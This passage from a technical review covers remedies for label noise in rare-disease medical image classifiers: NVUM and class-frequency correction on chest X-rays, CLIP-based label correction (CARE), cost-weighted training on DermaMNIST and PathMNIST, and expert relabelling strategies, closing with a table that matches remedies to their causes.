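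The researchers trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on two other collections with manual labels, OpenI and PadChest. The table gives AUROC.

| Training method | OpenI, all findings | PadChest, all findings | OpenI, hernia | PadChest, hernia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet (no protection against noise) | 0.837 | 0.833 | 0.898 | 0.867 |
| DivideMix | 0.709 | 0.762 | 0.663 | 0.721 |
| NVUM | 0.887 | 0.856 | 0.943 | 0.930 |

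NVUM ranked images of hernia, the rarest finding in ChestX-ray14, better than either alternative. DivideMix did much worse than the network with no protection.

A separate comparison over three runs suggests that a simpler remedy, correcting only for how common each finding is, provides much of the full method's benefit. On OpenI, this correction raised the mean AUROC from 0.829 with ordinary training to 0.858, and the full method reached 0.882. On PadChest, the correction provided about two-thirds of the full method's gain.

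None of these results includes recall. The correction could also cause false alarms that AUROC does not show. Suppose a finding has a share of 0.5%, and the network consistently gives an image a 2% probability of having it, which corresponds to a raw score of about −4. After the adjustment, the score settles at about 1.3, and the extra term pushes the network towards reporting the finding.

### Correcting labels with a pretrained model

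A network trained on the noisy dataset may not learn the rare class well enough to identify its wrong labels. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026) argues that at high noise rates, it is hard to tell mislabelled images from rare ones by selecting samples, weighting them or comparing image features. A model trained on other data can provide independent evidence of which labels are wrong.

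*CARE*, by Li and colleagues, corrects labels using CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions. It compares each training image's recorded label with two lists of likely classes. One list comes from matching the image to the class names, and the other from a version of CLIP trained further on the dataset. The lists are shorter for rare classes, so a rare-class label needs stronger support. Support accumulates over the epochs, and the class with the most becomes the new label.

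Before testing its full method, one study compared several ways of correcting a version of CIFAR-100 that had an imbalance ratio of 10 and half its labels wrong.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy, large classes | Medium classes | Small classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 86.2% | 84.9% | 82.9% | 84.8% |
| Noisy | 50% | 79.6% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Corrected alike in all classes, version 1 | 24% | 80.6% | 79.7% | 78.2% | 79.6% |
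| Corrected alike in all classes, version 2 | 25% | 77.0% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Corrected with CARE | 28% | 81.4% | 80.9% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

Version 2 halved the number of wrong labels but lowered accuracy. CARE left more wrong labels than the other two corrections but gave the best results.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the rare classes. After correcting the labels, they adjust training for the size of each class, and uncorrected labels in small classes distort that adjustment. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because version 2 lowered accuracy more on large classes than on small ones. Versions 1 and 2 had almost the same noise rate but differed by 2.8 points in accuracy, so the overall noise rate is a poor measure of whether a correction has worked.

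A second comparison, apparently in the same setting, reports label noise by class size. In the small classes, CARE lowered the noise from 73% to 53%, and accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.3%. This 5.0-point gain is larger than the 1.4 points in the first comparison, and accuracy before correction also differs by 6.5 points between the two. Accuracy rose in both comparisons, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

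Correction that ignores class size did more harm when the imbalance was worse. At an imbalance ratio of 100 with 50% noise, CLIP with an adjustment for class size reached 75.3%. Adding correction that ignores class size lowered this to 66.7%, while CARE raised it to 76.7%.

CLIP recognised 64.4% of these everyday photographs from the class names alone. A hospital should not assume that a pretrained model can recognise a dermatofibroma. It can first test the model on images with trusted labels. If the model identifies only 5 of 50 biopsy-confirmed dermatofibromas and labels the rest as naevi, its corrections are likely to create the rare-to-common errors they are meant to remove.

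### Making a missed disease cost more

Cost-weighted training multiplies each image's loss by a weight that depends on its recorded label. Pereira and Cordeiro gave malignant labels a weight of 20 on DermaMNIST and PathMNIST. In the table, the missed lesions, false alarms and risks are calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity. Each cell gives the result without weighting, then with it.

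| Dataset and noise | Method | Missed malignant images | False alarms | Risk at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST, 0% | Ordinary training | 114 → 58 | 204 → 390 | 1.24 → 0.77 |
| DermaMNIST, 20% | Ordinary training | 123 → 157 | 372 → 465 | 1.41 → 1.80 |
| DermaMNIST, 20% | Co-teaching | 150 → 85 | 231 → 424 | 1.61 → 1.06 |
| DermaMNIST, 40% | Ordinary training | 59 → 141 | 910 → 857 | 1.04 → 1.83 |
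| DermaMNIST, 40% | Co-teaching | 193 → 26 | 334 → 865 | 2.09 → 0.69 |
| PathMNIST, 40% | Ordinary training | 308 → 240 | 431 → 4,288 | 0.92 → 1.27 |
| PathMNIST, 40% | Co-teaching | 374 → 53 | 188 → 4,465 | 1.07 → 0.77 |

Weighting halved the number of missed lesions when the labels were correct. With 20% label noise, adding weights to ordinary training increased both missed malignant lesions and false alarms.

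Weighting helped Co-teaching on DermaMNIST at 20% noise. On PathMNIST at 40% noise, it produced a network with a sensitivity of 0.968 and a specificity of 0.192, which misclassified 81% of the benign images as malignant. The network's risk still fell from 1.07 to 0.77, but labelling every image malignant would give the same risk of 0.77.

A weight of 20 on the malignant class is dangerous here. With two classes, it makes an ideal classifier call an image malignant whenever the probability that its recorded label is malignant exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. At 20% uniform noise, even a certainly benign image has a 20% chance of a malignant label, so the ideal classifier calls every image malignant. Real networks may not go that far, because they also memorise individual labels.

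A developer who knows the noise rate can adjust the weight for it. At 20% uniform noise, a cut-off of 4.8% on the true probability corresponds to 22.9% on the recorded probability, which a weight of 3.4 produces. At 40% noise, the weight should be only 1.4. If the only errors are that 30% of malignant lesions are recorded as benign, the weight should rise to 29. These weights assume that the network learns the recorded probabilities accurately, so they are starting points for testing.

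Class weights can also make a small-loss filter discard malignant labels first, if the filter ranks images by weighted loss. With a weight of 20 for malignant images and 1 for benign ones, a malignant label with a predicted probability of 90% has a weighted loss of 2.1, the same as a benign label with a probability of 12%. The filter should therefore rank images by their unweighted losses.

Pereira and Cordeiro recommend combining the weights with UNICON, which selects images evenly across classes. They report an average risk of 2.00 for this combination on PathMNIST, but the value calculated from their published sensitivities and specificities is about 0.62.

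### Asking experts to relabel

Khanal and colleagues first train a network with a filter, then have an expert relabel some of the discarded images. A program chooses either the images the network is least certain about or a set that represents the variety of the discarded images. The expert relabels one batch, the network trains again with the new labels, and the cycle repeats up to eight times.

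On ISIC-2019, training with entirely correct labels gave a macro-F1 of 0.767. The method matched this after relabelling 3,152 of the 17,731 training images (18%) at 40% noise and 3,936 (22%) at 50%, using all eight rounds in both cases. At 40% noise, about 7,100 labels were wrong, so fewer than half of them needed correcting.

On long-tailed colon tissue, the method needed only 300 to 400 of 15,924 images. The published macro-F1 with correct labels is 0.894, but its standard deviation of 0.12 weakens this evidence.

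Matching the macro-F1 does not show that performance on dermatofibroma recovered. With eight classes, a fall of 0.20 in the F1 for dermatofibroma lowers macro-F1 by only 0.025, and small gains in other classes can offset that. Khanal and colleagues do not report recall by class after relabelling.

The expert in this experiment was simulated and always gave the correct diagnosis. Real experts make mistakes, and a few mistakes can make a large share of a rare class's labels wrong. For example, if 100 of the 3,936 relabelled images show dermatofibromas, an expert might recognise 90 of them and call 2% of the other images dermatofibromas. That would add 77 wrong labels to the 90 correct ones, so only 54% of the new dermatofibroma labels would be correct. Real experts also sometimes need a second opinion, which the simulated expert never did, so the number of images relabelled understates the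 number of readings.

Bernhardt and colleagues simulated annotators who could make mistakes. Each chosen image went to one annotator after another until one label had a majority. To decide which images to send first, they calculated:

priority = loss of the recorded label − uncertainty of the network

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the network's probabilities, which is high when they are spread over several classes. Suppose an image is labelled as a naevus, and the network gives dermatofibroma a probability of 0.90, naevus 0.05 and a third diagnosis 0.05. The loss is 3.0 and the entropy is 0.4, so the priority is the difference, 2.6. If the network instead gives naevus 0.10 and each of the others 0.45, the priority is 1.4. The first label is probably a clear mistake, while the second image may need several readings.

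A high loss is less harmful in this setting than in a filter. A filter would discard a correctly labelled dermatofibroma with a high loss, whereas here an expert reviews the image and confirms the label. But a dermatofibroma mislabelled as a naevus gets low priority for review if the network also classifies it as a naevus. Finding those cases requires a separate search of the common classes.

On chest X-rays with about 13% wrong labels, ranking the images brought the share of correct labels to 90% with a third of the readings that random choice needed. On everyday photographs with 30% wrong labels, relabelling a third of the training images raised a standard network's accuracy from 64.1% to 68.4%. Accuracy reached 70.9% when a self-supervised network chose the images, compared with 73.6% with correct labels. The gain in classification was smaller than in Khanal and colleagues' experiment,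 which suggests that results with a perfect expert are optimistic, although the two experiments use different images and starting points. Neither reports how recall on a rare diagnosis changed after relabelling.

*Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* relabelled medical images on a similar principle, selecting the 24,997 video frames on which a group of networks had the highest errors and correcting their labels by hand. Surgical tools are much easier to identify than rare diseases, so the experiment is a better guide to the workflow than to how accurately doctors would correct rare-disease labels.

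If experts also relabel test images, Bernhardt and colleagues advise choosing the images with a separate network, ideally one trained only on the test set. Otherwise the choice may reflect the mistakes of the classifier being tested.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table matches remedies to what the developer found when checking the labels, the filter and the classifier. The developer should compare every remedy with ordinary training by testing both on the same images with trusted labels, over enough runs to reveal occasional failures. Where several rows apply, it is usually best to correct the labels of the rare class first, because quotas, weights and corrected cut-offs all work better with more accurate labels.

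| What the developer found | Remedy to try first | Number that must improve | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most labels recorded as the rare class are wrong | Have experts re-read every image recorded as that class | Label purity, then recall and precision of the class | Real cases that the experts reject |
| Many real cases carry a common label | Search the common classes by network score and by report text, then relabel | Miss rate, then recall | Cases that both the label and the network miss |
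| The filter discards correct labels of the rare class | Switch the filter off, or use quotas if the class has high purity | Coverage, then recall compared with ordinary training | Purity of the selected labels |
| Labels are mostly correct, but the network rarely predicts the class | Lower the cut-off for the class, or adjust training for class size | Recall | False alarms and precision at the clinic's real share of cases |
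| AUROC for the class is near 0.5 | Collect more correctly labelled images | AUROC, then recall | Several images of the same lesion counted as separate cases |
| A missed case is much worse than a false alarm | Set the cut-off or training weight to match the costs and the noise | Missed cases and total risk | Risk of always predicting the disease |
| A pretrained model will correct the labels | Test it first on trusted images of the rare class | Purity and miss rate of the rare class after correction | Real cases relabelled as a common diagnosis |
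| Recall is low even with correct labels and ordinary training | Add images or other clinical information | Recall with correct labels | Effort spent on noise methods that cannot help |
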